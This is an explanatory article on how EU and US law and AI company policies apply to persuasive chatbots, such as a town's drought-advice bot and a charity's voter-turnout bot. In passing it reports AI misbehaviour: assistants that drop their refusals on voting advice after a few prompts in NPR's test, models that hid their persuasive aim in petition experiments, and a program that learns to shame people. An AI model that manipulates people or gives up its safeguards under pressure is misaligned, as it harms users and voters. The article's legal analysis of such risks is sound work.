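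The harm condition also excludes behaviour that most philosophical accounts would call manipulation, such as the late-night appeal to Marta's grief. The request would probably be legal under Article 5 if she gave €20, but it might not be if she gave away her savings. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Grief isn't on the list, and that ban also requires significant harm.

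*EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the law, explains that the Act's ban on "manipulative AI" is much narrower than it sounds and doesn't cover most of the consumer internet. Under *Recital 29* in the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. An ordinary request to take the bus should therefore be as acceptable as an ordinary car advert.

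A chatbot with a good aim could still break the ban. Suppose one exaggerated the danger of power cuts so much that elderly residents switched off their heating in January. The operator couldn't defend itself by saying that it wanted to save energy, because Article 5 has no exception for good causes. The ban could apply even if the operator didn't intend the harm. It is less clear how the ban applies to a program that learns in training to shame people into saving water. Article 5 covers the "effect" of a technique as well as its objective, but the technique must also be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and nobody chose to have the program shame people.

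A chatbot that told people to vote on the wrong day would be deceptive and would change their behaviour. But the recital describes significant harm mainly in terms of health and money, so it is unclear whether a court would count a lost vote.

### Is a non-partisan turnout chatbot high-risk?

The high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III of the Act include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or people's "voting behaviour", if voters see the system's output directly. These systems are legal, but their providers will have to assess and reduce risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. A small charity might find meeting these requirements harder than building the chatbot.

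The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define voting behaviour to include whether people vote at all. A system is covered if its provider specifically intends it to affect people's "choice or turnout", whether or not it succeeds and whether a party, a candidate or an advocacy group runs it.

On this reading, a charity's chatbot that tries to get people to vote is high-risk even if it never mentions a candidate. But the draft excludes neutral chatbots that give information on behalf of election authorities, such as when and where to vote. Resistbot's reminder gave the same kind of information, but to raise turnout. The same message could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on why the operator sends it. The Commission also looks at how providers advertise a system, so a charity that promises its funders extra voters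 could hardly claim that it only informs people.

Covering turnout makes some sense, because even a neutral reminder can help one side. But the draft guidelines would put a chatbot that reminds everyone on the electoral roll to vote in the same category as one that argues for a candidate, which seems excessive. The final guidelines could fix this by excluding non-partisan reminders sent to everyone or to a random sample.

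Operators have other ways to stay outside the category. A bot that follows fixed rules may not count as an AI system, so a scripted reminder like Resistbot's could fall outside the Act. A charity could also have a language model draft its messages, then review and send them itself, because the draft guidelines exclude tools that only help prepare campaign material. The Act exempts listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A chatbot that talks directly to voters and adapts to what it learns about them would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

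The same distinction affects voting advice. An AI chatbot designed to match voters with parties is high-risk, but a website that gives everyone the same questionnaire and scores the answers by a fixed formula isn't, because the Commission doesn't consider it an AI system.

General assistants stay out of the category if they have "sufficient safeguards", such as refusing to give voting advice or sticking to neutral facts. It isn't clear whether refusing is sufficient if the assistant stops refusing after a few prompts, as in NPR's test. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by EPD, a European network of democracy organisations, asks the Commission to state which safeguards would be sufficient.

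EPD also wants the category to cover software that analyses voters when its results feed directly into messages to them. The draft includes AI that targets political adverts but generally excludes back-office tools, because voters don't see what they produce. Yet choosing the recipients can matter more than writing the message, as it did in the environmental campaign in San Antonio.

The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The rules take effect in December 2027, but a system already in use by then won't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model might be such a change.

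### Disclosure and political advertising in Europe

Chatbot providers must now make sure that people know they are talking to an AI by the start of the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a public authority counts as a provider if it builds a chatbot, or has one built, and runs it under its own name. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

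Providers can leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The law firm William Fry describes this exception as narrow in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. Some people might think that a human was speaking for an animated whale, so its designers would be wise to include the notice. Campaigns that have a person write the first text and a model answer the replies would need to tell voters when the model takes over.

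The duty requires disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, but not of what it is meant to persuade people to do. A chatbot could say that it is an AI and still hide its aim, as the models did in the British petition experiments. Chen and colleagues also found that knowing a chatbot is an AI does not necessarily make people harder to persuade.

The EU's political advertising regulation requires some openness about aims. It covers messages from political actors, and messages from anyone else that are designed to influence an election, voting behaviour or the making of laws and are likely to do so. These messages must carry a label identifying them as political advertising and naming the sponsor, along with information about any targeting. Messages from official sources are exempt if they only explain how to vote or encourage voting. The regulation has no similar exemption for charities, so a charity's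 chatbot that encourages voting may need the label.

An environmental chatbot could need one too. Suggesting that people take the bus isn't an attempt to influence an election or a law, but a message paid for by a charity asking them to support a carbon tax that parliament is debating probably is. The regulation therefore gives operators another reason to ask for small personal changes instead of new policies. It isn't clear how the rules would apply to a chatbot that writes something different to each person, since the drafters mainly had ordinary adverts in mind.

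The regulation also limits online targeting. A sponsor may use personal data to target political adverts only if it got the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to this use. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. Newsletters to an organisation's own members and subscribers are exempt, but only if the sender doesn't use personal data to choose who gets which message. So a charity could send one reminder to its whole list more easily than pick out the likely supporters of one party.

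The Digital Services Act also requires the largest online platforms and search engines to reduce risks to elections. In November 2026 the Commission began consulting on new guidelines for them that focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). These duties would not apply to a city's or charity's chatbot, which would be far too small.

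### What a chatbot may do with personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly fills the gap on aims. An operator that uses personal data must tell people what it will use the data for, so the operator of a chatbot that uses Marta's parking records to reduce driving can't lawfully hide that purpose from her. The operator must also treat people fairly. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the research group Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the GDPR was already used to regulate manipulation based on personal data before the AI Act.

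A household's water or electricity readings are personal data if the operator can link them to someone who lives there. Detailed readings can show when people get up, go to bed or leave for a holiday. Before using them in a chatbot, a utility that collected them for billing has to show that the new use is compatible with the old one or find another legal basis, such as residents' consent. A public body might instead rely on a task it has by law, such as managing a drought. Either organisation should use no more data than the advice requires. Weekly totals are enough to tell people whether they are using less water, and they reveal much less than readings taken every few minutes.

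The GDPR gives political opinions extra protection. Organisations may use them only in certain cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. Political, philosophical and religious non-profits may also use such data about their members and regular contacts, with safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals such information only indirectly. A chatbot that guesses which party someone supports from their neighbourhood and their views on cars may therefore be handling political opinions.

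This is awkward for a turnout chatbot because people will volunteer their opinions. A user who gets a reminder may reply that all the parties are corrupt, or that they would never vote for the Greens. If the program saves the reply for the next conversation, the operator is storing a political opinion. A chatbot that only gives polling information does not need that opinion, so the simplest solution is to delete it.

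The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, though some states, including California, have their own. Campaigns can often get voter rolls that list people's names, addresses, past turnout and, in some states, party registration. An American campaign can therefore do much more targeting without people's consent than a European one can.

### American rules on bots and calls

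California's 2018 bot disclosure law forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so sell something or "influence a vote in an election". An operator that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

The law is narrower than the European rule because it requires an intent to deceive. A bot that gives correct polling hours without mentioning that it is a bot probably doesn't break it. Getting someone to vote, without favouring a candidate, also may not count as influencing a vote. Saving water is neither a vote nor a purchase, so this law wouldn't stop a utility's bot from posing as a helpful neighbour. It might not cover a charity appeal either, since a donation isn't obviously a purchase.

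Federal law is stricter about calls that use AI voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes voices generated by AI. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. A campaign must have consent before it uses an AI voice to call someone's mobile phone, even if the call only reminds them to vote. Non-profits can make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent.

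A federal trial judge could disagree with the FCC's ruling on AI voices, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that these courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the 1991 law. The ruling also doesn't help people who receive typed messages. The law restricts texts sent with certain automatic diallers, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, these generally include only equipment that produces numbers randomly or in sequence. The restriction often won't apply to a campaign that has a chatbot text people on a list.

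American lawmakers have less room to regulate political persuasion itself, because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. Rules about deception or the use of people's phones are easier to defend in court than a limit on how persuasive an argument can be.

### What AI companies allow

An operator that builds a chatbot on a company's model must also follow the company's usage policy. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its models for "political campaigning, lobbying", election interference or "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. A chatbot that supports a candidate would break this policy, and one that asks people to lobby for a carbon tax probably would too. The policy doesn't mention non-partisan reminders, so a charity would be wise to ask OpenAI before building a chatbot that sends them.

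Anthropic used to have a similarly broad ban but relaxed it in September 2025. Its revised policy bans uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or involve targeting voters. It also requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI, even where the law doesn't. Google's policy of December 2024 has no general ban on campaigning, but it forbids deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes. Google has also restricted Gemini's answers about elections, which may be why Gemini held out longest in NPR's test.

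A political party could use a model to write an honest speech under Anthropic's revised policy but not under OpenAI's. Companies can change their policies at any time, so operators should check the current version before each election.

The companies have separate rules for how their assistants should behave when nobody has given them a cause to promote. OpenAI's Model Spec says an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells it to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and by default not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Google says Gemini should give a balanced account of political topics unless a user asks for a particular view.

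These rules clearly prohibit an assistant from bringing up a candidate it favours while helping with a letter. They are harder to apply to everyday green advice. An assistant that suggests beans instead of beef in a chilli recipe might be pursuing an agenda or just offering a cheaper meal. The rules also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way.

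A company can cut off a customer that breaks its policy, but only if it notices the breach. It has even less control over models that people can download and run themselves. Their licences may forbid some political uses, but the developer can't see the conversations. A campaign that OpenAI turned away could train one of these models to be more persuasive, as the British researchers did.

### A water chatbot and a turnout chatbot

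Suppose the town with the shared reservoir is in the EU and pays a firm to build its drought chatbot. The town runs the chatbot under its own name, so it is responsible for telling residents that they are talking to an AI. Annex III covers AI used in supplying water only if it is a safety component, such as software that prevents dangerous failures. A chatbot that suggests shorter showers is not a safety component, so the town has none of the high-risk duties. Its main legal task is to justify its use of the meter readings.

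The AI Act lets the town decide much of what matters to residents. It doesn't require the town to publish the chatbot's instructions, accept a refusal as final or avoid guilt trips that do no serious harm. If the town did break the Act, it might not be fined, because each EU country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

Suppose a charity in the same country uses a language model to build a chatbot that encourages people to vote. It too must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. To be safe, it should also label the messages as political advertising, send them to everyone on its list and delete any political opinions that people volunteer. From December 2027 it may have to meet the high-risk requirements as well. The law would then be considerably stricter on a chatbot that sends friendly reminders to vote than on one that makes people feel guilty for washing.

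An American charity with the usual tax-exempt status may encourage people to vote, but not in a way that favours a candidate, so it can't choose recipients by which candidate they will probably support. It also can't offer people a prize for voting in a federal election, because paying for votes is a crime even when the voter is free to choose any candidate. The water utility could offer a prize for saving water.

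The most serious gap for the turnout chatbot is accuracy, because language models still get voting rules wrong. The EU's disclosure rule doesn't require the answers to be correct, and California's law targets deliberate deception, not honest mistakes. Europe's rules for high-risk AI will require an appropriate level of accuracy from December 2027, but they will probably exempt a chatbot that only gives neutral information on behalf of an election office. That exemption is hard to justify, because voters may rely on an official chatbot more than on any other.

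Regulators will also struggle to find out what chatbots tell people in private conversations. High-risk systems will have to keep logs that regulators can inspect, but the water chatbot won't have to.
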